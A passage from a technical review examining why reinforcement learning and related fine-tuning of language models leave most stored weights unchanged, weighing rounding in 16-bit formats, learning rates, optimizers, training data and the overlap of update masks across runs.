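The same weights keep changing, so a model that treats the changes as random fails. A small weight can change many times in a run because its possible stored values are close together. A larger weight whose master value lies near the midpoint between two stored values can flip from one to the other and back. If it ends where it started, a comparison of the first and last checkpoints counts it as unchanged. The master values of most other weights stay between the same two midpoints for hundreds of steps, so their stored values do not change.

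How long a weight's stored value stays unchanged depends on whether the weight's steps add up. If the gradient always has the same sign, the weight moves n times the learning rate in n steps. If the sign is random, most of the movement cancels, and the weight typically moves only about √n times the learning rate. The next table gives the approximate number of steps before the stored value changes for a weight that starts on a stored value.

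| Weight | Steady direction, rate 3×10⁻⁶ | Random direction, rate 3×10⁻⁶ | Steady direction, rate 2×10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 41 | 1,700 | 6 |
| 0.012 | 10 | 100 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning is closer to the random case. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, trained the same 1.7-billion-weight model by SFT and by RLVR with the same Adam settings, including a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. At step 50 they compared the newest gradient with Adam's running average of the earlier ones, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.997 in SFT and −0.007 in RLVR, so the SFT gradient continued in the direction of the earlier ones, while the RLVR gradient was almost unrelated to them. The comparison covers only one step in each of two runs, and a few very large gradients can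 dominate cosine similarity, so the contrast may be less extreme for the typical weight. Still, it suggests that SFT would move weights further than RLVR even at the same learning rate.

In a rough calculation with the same bell curve of weights and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, steps in random directions would leave about 80% of the stored weights unchanged after 300 steps and about half unchanged after 3,000, which is within the range that Zhu and colleagues observed. Steps in a constant direction would change nearly all of the stored weights within 300 steps. The calculation is crude, though. At a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁶ it implies, like the earlier calculation, that about 10% of the stored weights change per step, far more than Miahi and Belilovsky measured.

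### Are large weights frozen?

In an earlier version of their paper, Miahi and Belilovsky make the stronger claim that about 96% of weights "cannot receive updates" at a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁶. They reason that a step of one learning rate is less than 1/256 of any weight above 0.00077. Even for steps of ten learning rates, their loosest bound for Adam, they describe weights above 0.0077 as "effectively frozen".

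This is true of a trainer that keeps no master copy. The weight at 0.050049 would need a single step of at least 0.00012 to round to the next stored value. The bound on step size allows at most 0.00003, so rounding would return the weight to 0.050049 after every step, however long the run lasted.

The claim is false when training keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights. The master copy keeps each small step, and the stored weight changes once enough steps have accumulated. The paper's own appendix estimates that a weight of 0.01 needs about 13 consistent steps before its stored value changes. The later version also says that accumulated steps can eventually cross a rounding boundary.

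Published checkpoints support the correction. The earlier version of the paper gives median weights of about 0.012 for the models it covers, so fewer than half of their weights were below 0.0077. But the two ProRL runs changed more than 60% of the weights in their parent model. Unless that model has unusually small weights, or the runs used a much higher learning rate, many weights above 0.0077 changed when they should have stayed frozen.

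### Raising the learning rate or the precision

If sparsity comes from steps too small for the storage format, larger steps or a finer format should reduce it, and researchers have tried both.

Miahi and Belilovsky varied the GRPO learning rate from 5×10⁻⁷ to 5×10⁻⁶ and identified it as the main control on sparsity. The effect was modest over this range, with more than 97% of the stored weights identical even between checkpoints 32 steps apart. Pure bfloat16 training, if they used it, would help explain such a high figure. Above about 5×10⁻⁶, training became unstable. They argue that reinforcement learning is sparse in practice because the learning rates at which it works happen to be small enough that rounding hides most weight changes. However, the best SFT rate in the OLMo 2 sweep, 4×10⁻⁶, is also in this range.

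Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate to lift the hidden steps above the rounding threshold. They report that the sparsity largely disappeared, and treat this as evidence against the explanation in the 2025 study by Mukherjee and colleagues, which attributed sparsity to zero gradients. The direct gradient measurements are also evidence against it.

*Do We Need Adam?* includes an unplanned test of the same idea, because PPO trains a critic alongside the model. In a run on Qwen3-8B with AdamW, the critic's learning rate was 10⁻⁵, ten times the model's. About 61% of the critic's weights changed, compared with 12% of the model's. The learning rate may not be the only reason, because the critic also learns a different task. It learns to match numerical targets, which is closer to supervised learning.

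The evidence on precision comes from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), a study of why reinforcement learning makes models forget less than SFT does. Zhu and colleagues summarise it as finding that most of the sparsity vanished when the weights were in 32-bit format, and that task performance did not improve. Miahi and Belilovsky cite it for the stronger claim that pure 32-bit training eliminates sparsity. The model learned its task about as well with little or no sparsity, so reinforcement learning does not seem to need it.

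Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding does not fully explain the sparsity. Because their training framework keeps optimizer states in 32 bits, they conclude that sparsity also requires a consistent bias in where the optimizer makes its larger changes. This reasoning is weak, because a 16-bit checkpoint can hide small net changes even when the optimizer uses 32 bits. However, such a bias could help explain which stored weights stay the same. Rounding and small steps can explain why many do, but weight size alone may not explain which ones. Zhu and colleagues also argue that the steps stay small because of a limit on how far each one shifts the model's output probabilities.

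### Longer runs

Weight movement accumulates, so a longer run should leave fewer weights unchanged, and this seems to hold within a single run. Zhu and colleagues saved checkpoints of a 1.5-billion-weight model after 240, 720 and 1,200 updates and found that the share of changed weights kept growing. Mukherjee and colleagues report that sparsity fell steadily in their 2026 runs with AdamW. Their Qwen3-1.7B model had 91.1% of its weights unchanged after 270 steps on mathematics, and 86.7% after 500 steps on synthetic puzzles that grew harder as the model improved.

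Between runs, duration is a poor guide:

- In the PRIME run, the 2025 study found that sparsity settled near 80% as training went on.
- DeepSeek-R1-Zero still had 86% of its weights unchanged after about 8,000 steps.
- The two long ProRL runs, one of them more than 3,000 steps, had only 38.4% and 36.3% unchanged.

R1-Zero trained for more than twice the minimum number of steps reported for ProRL, yet the share of its weights that changed appears to be less than a quarter of ProRL's. Part of the gap arises because the PRIME and R1-Zero figures use the fixed tolerance and the ProRL figures use the relative test. The models also differ enormously in size, and the developers chose their own learning rates. "Step" can also mean different things. Zhu and colleagues' own training makes four optimizer updates for each batch of responses, which a developer could report as one step or four.

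The levelling off in PRIME is less puzzling. If the steps point in random directions, a weight has to train four times as long to move twice as far. The small weights also change first, and the remaining weights have to move farther because their representable values are farther apart. Sparsity would then fall quickly at first and slowly later, and a plot of it could look flat well before it reached a true limit.

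### Changing the optimizer

All the examples so far used Adam or AdamW. Unlike them, plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does not adjust for the size of each weight's gradient, so small gradients produce small steps.

Mukherjee and colleagues compared Adam, SGD and two hybrids. RMSProp keeps Adam's adjustment for gradient size but drops momentum, the running average of gradients. SGD with momentum does the reverse. The table gives the share of weights unchanged after GRPO training, using the fixed tolerance of 10⁻⁵.

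| Model and task | AdamW | RMSProp | SGD with momentum | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 91.30% | 86.47% | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | 91.09% | 86.43% | 99.94% | 99.94% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, code | 92.01% | not reported | not reported | 99.94% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, synthetic puzzles | 86.69% | not reported | not reported | 99.84% |

The models trained with SGD were about as good. Over six benchmarks, Qwen3-8B averaged 55.6% with AdamW and 55.8% with SGD when its answers could run to about 3,000 tokens, and 69.5% and 70.0% with a limit of about 8,000. On code, SGD did clearly better. For the same model and task, then, the choice of optimizer alone can take the share of changed weights from 8.7% to 0.01% with little effect on the result. (SGD's updates also have a lower effective rank.)

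The researchers conjecture that Adam's adjustment is responsible because it enlarges the steps of weights with small gradients, making some of those steps big enough to survive rounding. Under SGD, they stay small and rounding hides them. The hybrid optimizers fit this account. The two with the adjustment give 86% to 92% sparsity, and the two without it give more than 99.8%.

Different step sizes complicate the comparison between SGD and AdamW. SGD ran at a learning rate of 0.1 and AdamW at 10⁻⁶, but the rates are not directly comparable because AdamW also divides by the typical size of the gradient. In a training run on code, this division raised AdamW's effective rate to between 1 and 10 for most weights, so SGD at 0.1 takes a step 10 to 100 times smaller for the same gradient. Some of SGD's extra sparsity must therefore come from smaller steps overall, rather than from how each optimizer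 distributes movement among the weights. SGD also trained successfully at a rate of 1, and measuring the sparsity of that run would help separate the two explanations.

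## Whether training on the model's own outputs is the cause

Rounding hides small weight updates under any training method, so it cannot by itself explain why reinforcement learning usually changes fewer weights than SFT. Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) conjecture that the difference comes from the training data, because a model needs little adjustment to learn from text to which it already assigns high probability. Reinforcement learning mostly uses such text, while SFT usually does not.

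If training on the model's own outputs is what makes updates sparse, SFT on a model's own answers should leave most weights unchanged, and a preference method such as DPO should change most weights when its data are unfamiliar to the model.

### Why familiar text might move the weights less

Suppose a model gives answer A to a question 90% of the time and answer B 10% of the time, and a single parameter z, the log-odds of A, determines these probabilities. A training example containing A produces a gradient of 0.1 on z, while one containing B produces a gradient of −0.9. The gradient from the less familiar answer is nine times as large in magnitude, as the conjecture suggests.

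Adam, however, moves the weight by about one learning rate per step whether the steady gradient is 0.1 or 0.9. The simple form of the argument therefore holds for plain gradient descent but not for Adam, the optimizer nearly everyone uses.

A better argument, which the 2025 paper does not make, is that unfiltered training on a model's own outputs has no direction on average. Suppose a model answers A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. In ten of its own answers, it sees A nine times and B once on average. Each A pulls it towards A by 0.1 and the B pulls it away by 0.9, so the total is 9 × 0.1 − 0.9 = 0. This holds for any model, because the average of ∇log π(y|x) over the model's own responses is the gradient of the sum of their probabilities, which is always 1. Scoring or filtering the answers adds a direction, but the pull towards correct answers may be weak compared with the noise from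 which answers the model happened to write. This would explain why the gradients in *Do We Need Adam?* were much less consistent in RLVR than in SFT, and so why Adam's steps add up to less movement.

### Swapping the data

Mukherjee and colleagues tested the conjecture by pairing SFT with familiar data and DPO with unfamiliar data. For SFT, they used Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on its own answers, with the wrong ones removed by rejection sampling. They also measured a public checkpoint trained with RAFT++, which repeats the cycle of sampling, filtering and training. For DPO on unfamiliar data, they skipped the SFT stage that usually comes first.

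| Model | Training | Data familiar to the model | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SFT on its own filtered answers | yes | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RAFT++ | yes | 69.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO after SFT | yes | 81.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ordinary SFT | no | 6.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | no | 6.8% |
| Zephyr 7B | DPO | no | 7.7% |

The pattern matches what the conjecture predicts, regardless of what the method is called. The paper's text differs slightly from its table, giving "around 90.0%" for the first row and 6.8% for Zephyr.

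The rejection-sampling result is weaker evidence than it looks, because SFT on rejection-sampled answers is very close to reinforcement learning. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison, the reward multiplies each response's ∇log π(y|x). If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average of this product over the model's responses equals the share of correct answers times the average of ∇log π(y|x) over the correct ones. So for a single prompt, SFT on the filtered answers starts out in the same direction as reinforcement learning. The result still shows that the SFT loss does not always produce a dense update.

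The two Qwen rows also fit the conjecture poorly. RAFT++ keeps sampling new answers from the model as it changes, so its data should stay close to what the model currently produces, while a single round of rejection sampling trains the model on answers from an older version of itself. Yet RAFT++ changed more than three times as many weights. A longer run or a higher learning rate could explain that, but either could also explain other differences in the table.

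The DPO rows matter most because they apply the same method to different data. The 7.7% figure for Zephyr is hard to reconcile with Shiromani's exact count, which found that the DPO stages of a group of models including Zephyr left at least 26% of the weights identical. The 2025 paper used a fixed tolerance, which could only have raised its figure. So either the 7.7% comes from a different run, or the comparison started from a checkpoint before SFT and the difference includes a full SFT update. The Llama figure for DPO matches the one for ordinary SFT to the decimal, and the DPO row lists a parent model that had already had SFT, although the text describes DPO without SFT. The paper gives no learning rate for the rejection-sampling run or for DPO on unfamiliar data.

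### The penalty for drifting away

The KL penalty, rather than familiar data, might be what keeps the model near its starting point, so Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using GRPO with and without it. Training left 69.8% of the weights unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it. They also report that SimPO, which uses no reference model, leaves most weights unchanged.

A one-point difference rules out the explicit penalty as the main cause in this setting, but not other limits on how far the weights move, such as a low learning rate. The researchers also say that gradient clipping has little effect, but give no separate figure for it. Gradient clipping scales down a gradient whose overall length exceeds a set limit, and differs from the clipping of probability ratios in PPO and GRPO.

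### A bound on each step

In the first part, or "gate", of their three-part theory, Zhu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning limits how far the policy moves even without a penalty. They model each step as fitting the policy to a target, which is a reference distribution with the probabilities of high-reward responses raised. If the step is small enough, the policy moves no further, in KL divergence, than its distance to that target. In SFT, the target is a distribution from another source, which may be far from the policy.

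The theory then turns a limit on the change in outputs into a limit on the change in weights:

‖ΔW‖ ≤ √(2K/μ).

The left side is the length of the update, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. K is the upper limit on how much the step changes the model's output probabilities, measured as a KL divergence. μ is the lowest curvature in the directions the update uses, where curvature means how strongly the outputs respond to changes in the weights. For a small step of length d, the KL divergence is at least about ½μd². If this divergence cannot exceed K, then d² cannot exceed 2K/μ, which gives the bound.

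With K = 0.02 and μ = 4, the update has a length of at most 0.1. If μ, the curvature in the flattest direction, is 0.04 instead, the limit rises to 1. A model with billions of weights probably has many directions that barely affect its outputs, so the bound could be very loose. Zhu and colleagues do not give a value for μ, because measuring curvature directly takes too much computation for models that write long answers.

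Clipping can substitute for the KL penalty because it also discourages large changes in probability. PPO and its relatives divide each token's new probability by the probability it had when the model generated it. Once this ratio leaves the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε in the direction that the reward favours, pushing it further does not improve the objective. For small changes, the KL divergence is about half the average squared distance of the ratio from 1, so if every ratio stays in range, the divergence is at most about ε²/2, or 0.02 for ε = 0.2. Ratios can still leave the range, since learning from one token can shift the probability of another. Even so, Zhu and colleagues found that the divergence stayed bounded in a run with DAPO, a relative of GRPO that uses clipping and no penalty.

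The bound applies to one step. Each new step starts from the current model, so the argument doesn't show that the final weights stay close to the parent's. A thousand steps in the same direction could move the weights a thousand times as far as one step would.

The bound also doesn't determine how many weights change. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an update of length 0.1 could move every weight by 0.000024, which rounding would hide in most of them, or move only 100 weights by 0.01 each. Nothing in the formula is specific to reinforcement learning. A single SFT step at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ also changes the outputs very little, even if its target is distant. The theory therefore explains a difference in sparsity only if SFT takes larger steps than reinforcement learning or keeps moving in the same direction for longer.

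### The compared runs had different learning rates

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, looked up the learning rates used to train the public checkpoints that Mukherjee and colleagues compared. The median was 5×10⁻⁶ for the three SFT stages and 5×10⁻⁷ for the nine preference and reinforcement-learning stages with a published rate. Three models went through both kinds of stage.

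| Model | SFT learning rate | Learning rate of the next stage | SFT rate relative to the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 5×10⁻⁶ | 5×10⁻⁷ (DPO) | 10 times |
| Tülu 3 70B | 2×10⁻⁶ | 5×10⁻⁷ (DPO) | 4 times |
| Eurus-2 7B | 2×10⁻⁵ | 5×10⁻⁷ (PRIME) | 40 times |

So the main contrast between dense SFT and sparse reinforcement learning is also a contrast between high and low learning rates. But the learning rate doesn't fully explain the difference. SFT of the 70B model at 2×10⁻⁶ left at most 15% of the weights unchanged, while the PPO run on a Mistral model at half that rate left 80.8% unchanged. Model size, training length and gradient consistency could all contribute to this gap.

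The mistral-orpo-beta checkpoint fits neither explanation. Its developers trained the base Mistral 7B directly on fixed preference pairs, with no SFT stage first. The learning rate was 8×10⁻⁶, higher than in either Tülu SFT run. Unfamiliar data and a high learning rate should both have produced a dense update, but about three quarters of the weights did not change.

### A matched experiment

To isolate the effect of the data, an experiment would start every run from the same parent model and use the same prompts, loss, optimizer, learning rate, batch size and number of steps. Only the source of the responses would differ. This is difficult to do when comparing SFT with reinforcement learning because they learn from different signals.

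Distillation avoids the problem. A small student model learns to match a larger teacher's next-token probabilities, which the teacher can supply for any text. The student can therefore train with the same loss on either the teacher's responses (off-policy) or its own (on-policy).

Piskorz and colleagues ran this comparison on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems, using a Llama 3.2 student with about 1 billion weights and a Llama 3.1 teacher with 8 billion. Each run took 150 AdamW steps of 32 prompts. They tested two learning rates and two versions of the loss, forward and reverse KL, and ran every configuration with three random seeds. Forward KL penalises the student for giving low probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher, and reverse KL penalises it for giving high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. They counted a weight as unchanged if it moved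 by less than 10⁻⁶.

| Learning rate | Weights unchanged, across both data sources and both losses |
|---|---|
| 1×10⁻⁵ | 85.3% to 89.6% |
| 5×10⁻⁵ | 51.9% to 60.0% |

In every matched pair, training on the teacher's text left at least as many weights unchanged as training on the student's own. In a finer sweep of learning rates from 1×10⁻⁵ to 6×10⁻⁵ on the arithmetic task, sparsity fell almost linearly as the rate rose, whichever model wrote the text. With forward KL, accuracy on the target tasks was 71% to 73% at both main rates, so the sparser runs had learned the tasks about as well as the denser ones.

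The researchers also varied the source of the text gradually by mixing the two models' log-probabilities, with a setting of −1 reproducing the teacher and +1 the student. They also tested settings outside this range, which exaggerated whatever one model preferred and the other did not. Sparsity depended only slightly on this setting. The result also held without gradient clipping, in a second model family, and in single runs on mathematics problems whose answers averaged 622 tokens.

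This is direct evidence against the claim that training on a model's own outputs makes updates sparse, but it tests only part of the claim. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own choice of tokens, whereas in distillation the student always learns from the teacher's choices. With forward KL, the gradient on each token's score is the student's probability minus the teacher's, which is nonzero wherever the two models disagree, even on text the student wrote. The main experiment therefore lacks the cancellation that might make reinforcement-learning updates sparse. A follow-up replaced the full set of probabilities with a single sampled token, which brings back some of the noise, and the learning rate still governed sparsity.

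The learning rates are another limitation. Both are above 5×10⁻⁶, the level at which Miahi and Belilovsky found that reinforcement learning became unstable.

The number format may matter too. The students' listed training settings do not mention a 32-bit master copy of the weights. Without one, a step of 10⁻⁵ can change only weights smaller than about 0.004. If the weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, about 15% of them are that small, close to the 10% to 15% that changed. For a step of 5×10⁻⁵, the same calculation gives 56%, compared with a measured 40% to 48%. If the larger weights could not change, the learning rate would have largely determined how many weights changed, and any effect of steadier gradients from one source of text could not have shown up. However, the match is only approximate, and even with a master copy, small steps that mostly cancel out could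 produce similar figures.

### On-policy distillation without a reward

In *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured weight changes from on-policy distillation in seven pairs of checkpoints with 1 to 7 billion weights. The student models learned mathematics, visual geometry and multi-step agent tasks. Between 63.7% and 83.0% of the weights were unchanged at the fixed tolerance of 10⁻⁵. An exact comparison in bfloat16 lowers these figures by less than four percentage points.

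On-policy distillation produces sparse updates even though it provides feedback on every token, as SFT does. This rules out the explanation that RLVR's updates are sparse simply because the model receives so little information, a single score for a whole response.

The most useful comparison starts from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Yu and colleagues used two teachers, DeepScaleR and JustRL, which other developers had trained from this model with RLVR. They trained the student on its own responses with feedback from each teacher, and separately ran SFT on that teacher's answers to the same prompts.

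| Training | DeepScaleR | JustRL |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR, producing the teacher | 77.9% unchanged | 34.7% unchanged |
| On-policy distillation from the teacher | 83.0% unchanged | 69.8% unchanged |
| SFT on the teacher's answers | 26.6% unchanged | 29.0% unchanged |

(The first entry also helps with the earlier disagreement over DeepScaleR. Its developers released it in 32-bit format. After rounding it to bfloat16, Yu and colleagues found 77.4% of the weights exactly identical, so the fixed tolerance adds only half a point. The 53.8% that Zhu and colleagues report probably comes from applying their test to unrounded weights.)

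On-policy distillation and SFT used the same parent, teacher and prompts, and their updates differ by 41 to 56 percentage points. But the SFT runs used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, ten times that of on-policy distillation, and passed over the data three times instead of once, in smaller batches. With about 17,000 prompts, SFT took roughly 3,200 optimizer steps and on-policy distillation took 530. If every step had the full learning rate and pointed the same way, the SFT runs could have moved a weight 60 times as far. The real ratio is lower, partly because the SFT learning rate declined during training. Measured by the length of the whole update, SFT moved the weights 17 times as far with DeepScaleR as the teacher and 6 times as far with JustRL, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the difference comes from the source of the text.

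The two on-policy distillation runs are better matched with each other. They have the same parent, prompts, learning rate and schedule, and both train on the student's own responses. Yet changing the teacher from DeepScaleR to JustRL raised the share of changed weights from 17% to 30%. JustRL's weights are also much further from the student's, at 0.50% of their overall size compared with 0.07% for DeepScaleR. Plausibly, a more distant teacher keeps moving the student's weights in a consistent direction for longer. If so, part of the original intuition would still hold, but the amount a model has to learn would matter more than who wrote the text.

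JustRL shows that training a model on its own outputs is not enough to make the update sparse. RLVR changed 65% of the parent model's weights to produce JustRL, almost as many as the 71% changed by SFT on JustRL's answers, starting from the same parent.

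## Which weights change, and whether they are the same in every run

Separate training runs from one parent model change many of the same weights, although two runs could each change 30% of the weights without any overlap. Mukherjee and colleagues take the overlap as a sign that a pretrained model contains a subnetwork that reinforcement learning consistently updates. A simpler explanation is that small weights are the easiest to change in a 16-bit format, so every run changes them.

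### Measuring the overlap

The update mask of a run marks every position in the model where the weight changed. For two runs A and B,

overlap = (weights changed by both) / (weights changed by A).

Suppose run A changes 40 of a model's 100 weights, run B changes 20, and 15 weights are changed by both. B then changed 37.5% of the weights that A changed, and A changed 75% of the weights that B changed. The chance level for each figure is the share of all weights that the other run changed. If the positions were unrelated, B would on average change 20% of A's weights, and A would change 40% of B's.

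Mukherjee and colleagues made three comparisons in their 2025 study.

| What differed | Weights changed by each run | First run's changes repeated by the second (chance) | Second run's changes repeated by the first (chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 36.7% and 36.7% | 60.5% (36.7%) | 60.6% (36.7%) |
| Training data | 36.7% and 14.6% | 26.7% (14.6%) | 67.1% (36.7%) |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 12.9% and 23.0% | 59.1% (23.0%) | 33.2% (12.9%) |

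The runs in the top two rows all used DPO and started from the SFT stage of Tülu 3 8B. The last row compares a DPO run with the public PRIME model, and both started from the same Eurus parent. Only PRIME sampled its own responses during training, so no row compares two runs of reinforcement learning in the narrower sense.

In the seed comparison, a weight had a 60.5% chance of changing in one run if it changed in the other, and about a 23% chance if it didn't. The ratio of observed to chance overlap is 1.6 in the seed comparison and 2.6 in the last row. Because overlap cannot exceed 100%, the ratio in the seed comparison could not have been higher than 2.7, so the larger ratio in the last row doesn't mean those two runs were more alike.

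### Independent RLVR runs

Zhu and colleagues compared five public RLVR checkpoints that different developers trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, using different data and algorithms. They measured the Jaccard overlap between runs, which is the number of weights that both runs changed divided by the number that at least one changed (15/45, or 0.33, in the example above). For the matrices in one middle layer, the average overlap over pairs of runs was 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance.

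The typical pair of runs has a Jaccard overlap of 0.58, compared with 0.43 expected by chance. If both runs change a share p of the weights, the chance value is p/(2 − p), so 0.43 corresponds to a p of about 60%. A Jaccard overlap of J means that 2J/(1 + J) of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other, which is 73% for 0.58. So out of every 100 weights, each run changed about 60, and 44 changed in both, where chance would give 36. The overlap is only modestly above chance, partly because runs that change this many weights would share many of them anyway.

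*To Mix or To Merge* (2026), a study of how to train one model for several kinds of task, has a better-controlled comparison. It trained five models from the same SFT parent with GRPO, one each on mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and tool use, using the same learning rate and 400 steps for each. Each run changed about 30% of the weights. In the layer examined most closely, the Jaccard overlap between the weights changed in two runs was 0.45 to 0.48, against 0.18 by chance. About 63% of the weights changed in one run therefore also changed in another, compared with 30% by chance. For mathematics and coding, the overlap was nearly the same in all nine layers checked.

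The kind of task made almost no difference to how much the masks overlapped. The mask for mathematics overlapped with the mask for tool use as much as with the mask for coding. If the masks showed which parts of the model each skill depends on, the masks for related skills should have overlapped more.

### Layers and stripes

The changes are spread fairly evenly through the network. Mukherjee and colleagues found similar sparsity in almost every layer and matrix of one model trained with DPO and one trained with PRIME, and Yu and colleagues found the same for on-policy distillation. Wu and colleagues report that RLVR changes few weights in the token embeddings and the output head, while SFT changes the output head substantially.

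The clearest exception is the normalisation layers, where almost nothing changes. A likely reason is that normalisation weights, which start pretraining at 1, are usually far larger than the rest. For a weight between 0.5 and 1, the stored value changes only after a net movement of about 0.002, which takes nearly 4,000 full steps in one direction at a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁷.

Within a matrix, the changes form bands. Zhu and colleagues counted how many of the five runs changed each position. The counts form horizontal bands in the query, key and value matrices of the attention layer and vertical bands in its output matrix. The rows of those first three matrices and the columns of the output matrix both correspond to the internal coordinates of attention heads, the units that attention is divided into, so the bands follow the same structure in all four. In a separate run, the bands appeared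 early and stayed in the same positions as training continued. Changes to Llama and Mistral models form similar bands.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates a lasting bias in where reinforcement learning can change a model's weights. The stripes rule out changes scattered at random. But rows differ in the typical size of their weights, and a row of small weights would appear as a stripe in every run.

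### Could small weights explain the overlap?

Stored values are closer together near zero, so a smaller update is enough to change a small weight. Miahi and Belilovsky estimate that this effect alone would cause rounding to hide 95% to 98% of the changes in a single step. Zhu and colleagues found more changes than expected among small weights and attribute the excess to this effect.

Yu and colleagues found that the smallest 10% of weights in a matrix accounted for 29.7% of the changes in DeepScaleR, an RLVR model, and 36.7% in a model trained by on-policy distillation. Roughly 66% of these smallest weights changed in DeepScaleR, compared with 22% of all weights. In SFT, the smallest 10% accounted for only about 12% of the changes, but this contrast is weaker than it looks. The SFT run changed 73% of all weights, so the smallest 10% could not have accounted for more than 14% of the changes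 even if every one of them had changed.

To estimate how much overlap weight size would produce by itself, we model two runs on a model with no special subnetwork, whose weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02. Each run independently changes every weight by a random amount drawn from a second bell curve. We adjust only the width of this second curve, so that each run changes as many stored weights as the real one did. With 30% of weights changed, this gives the following shares.

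| Size of weight | Share that changes in one run |
|---|---|
| 0.031 to 0.063 | almost none |
| 0.016 to 0.031 | 3% |
| 0.008 to 0.016 | 28% |
| 0.004 to 0.008 | 59% |
| 0.001 to 0.002 | 89% |

The small weights change in nearly every run, so the masks overlap even though the movements are unrelated. The next table compares the predicted overlap with the measured overlap. Each row gives the share of weights changed in the first-named run that also changed in the other.

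| Runs compared | Chance | Predicted from weight size | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, two seeds | 37% | 60% | 61% |
| DPO, different data | 15% | 29% | 27% |
| DPO and PRIME | 23% | 60% | 59% |
| RLVR, five public checkpoints | 60% | 71% | 73% |
| RLVR, five kinds of task | 30% | 62% | 63% |
| RLVR and on-policy distillation, a vision-language model | 33% | 72% | 75% |
| On-policy distillation and RLVR, where the RLVR model was the teacher | 22% | 56% | 68% |
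| On-policy distillation, two teachers | 30% | 66% | 79% |
| On-policy distillation, one teacher, different prompts | 30% | 57% | 72% |

In the top six rows, weight size accounts for nearly all of the overlap above chance. The prediction is rough, because real matrices differ in scale and some weights move more than others. If the typical movement varied a lot between weights, the predicted overlap would be lower, and the runs might also share a tendency to change particular weights for reasons other than size.

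*To Mix or To Merge* also provides a separate check, because it reports the overlap under a stricter test that counts only weights that changed by more than 1% of their own size. The overlap expected by chance fell to 0.05, which implies that about 10% of weights passed, but the observed overlap between mathematics and coding was still 0.41. With the same movements as before and no further adjustment, the calculation gives 9% of weights passing and an overlap of 0.42. A movement of a given length is a larger fraction of a small weight, so the stricter test selects mainly the smallest weights, which both runs change.

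The last three rows, all from Yu and colleagues, have 12 to 15 percentage points more overlap than weight size predicts. A likely reason is that the runs in each pair shared some of their training signal. In one pair, the RLVR model was the other model's teacher, and the other pairs had either the same prompts or the same teacher. An unusual parent is probably not the reason, because the prediction was nearly right for the five public RLVR checkpoints, which have the same parent.

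A direct test would compare real masks with random masks that contain the same share of changes at each weight size. The four studies use random masks that match only the total number of changes, a baseline that almost any gentle training would beat. If weight size is the main cause, SFT with a low enough learning rate should produce much the same mask as reinforcement learning from the same parent model.

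### Rotating and shuffling a layer

Zhu and colleagues tried to find the cause of the overlap by applying two operations to parts of Qwen3-4B-Base before training. Both change a layer's weights without changing what the model computes. A rotation mixes the coordinates inside each attention head of the value matrix and undoes the mixing in the output matrix. A permutation reorders the heads throughout the layer.

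In one experiment, researchers rotated and permuted layer 20 of a model and only rotated layer 25. They then trained the model and compared the set of weights that changed with the set from an ordinary run. The overlap fell to chance in the two altered layers and remained high in the others. The researchers call this strong causal evidence that the geometry of the pretrained weights determines where changes occur.

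This is strong evidence that the positions depend on the parent's weights rather than on something like the training software. But it doesn't show whether geometry or weight size determines them, because both operations also move the small weights. After a permutation, a small weight is in a different place, so a position-by-position comparison with the original model will miss it whether geometry or size made it change. A rotation can remove the small weights, which would have changed most easily. For example, if a head has the neighbouring weights 0.001 and 0.05, rotating them by 45 degrees gives values of about 0.036 and 0.035.

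Comparing the 32-bit master copies would separate the explanations better. Almost every master weight moves, so researchers could take the 30% that moved farthest in each run and check whether they are the same. Rounding would not affect that comparison, so any overlap above chance would have to come from the training itself.

### Training only the subnetwork

Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether the weights that full training leaves unchanged matter. They trained a model in full and recorded which weights had changed. They then retrained the parent model with the same data and settings, but set the gradient to zero for every weight that had not changed the first time. The resulting model matched the fully trained one within 10⁻⁵ on 94.0% of weights with DPO and 90.5% with PRIME.

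Most of that agreement follows from the design. Weights outside the mask barely changed in the full run and could not change in the restricted one, so they match automatically. If the DPO run resembled the public Tülu 3 8B model, an untouched copy of the parent would match 81.4% of its weights. The restricted run would then have reproduced about two thirds of the remaining 18.6%. The same estimate for PRIME, using the public model's 77.0%, is 59% of the changed weights. Both figures are high, but the runs used the same data, and a weight that shifts by one stored value can only go up or down.

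The paper also reports that the two models are "100% identical" at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴. This tells us almost nothing about whether the restricted run found the same solution, because nearly all of the untouched parent's weights would pass the same test. Suppose training moved the weights by 0.1% overall, which is within the range Shiromani found for Olmo 3 models trained by reinforcement learning. If the root-mean-square size of the weights is 0.02, the root-mean-square change is 0.00002, and the tolerance is five times that. At most one weight in 25 can have changed by that much, so at least 96% of the parent's weights would pass even in the worst case. The bell-curve calculation, adjusted to the DPO run's 18.6% of changed weights, gives about 99.96%, which also rounds to 100%.

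The test scores are better evidence:

- The DPO model averaged 41.9% on five benchmarks when only the subnetwork was trained, compared with 40.3% after full training.
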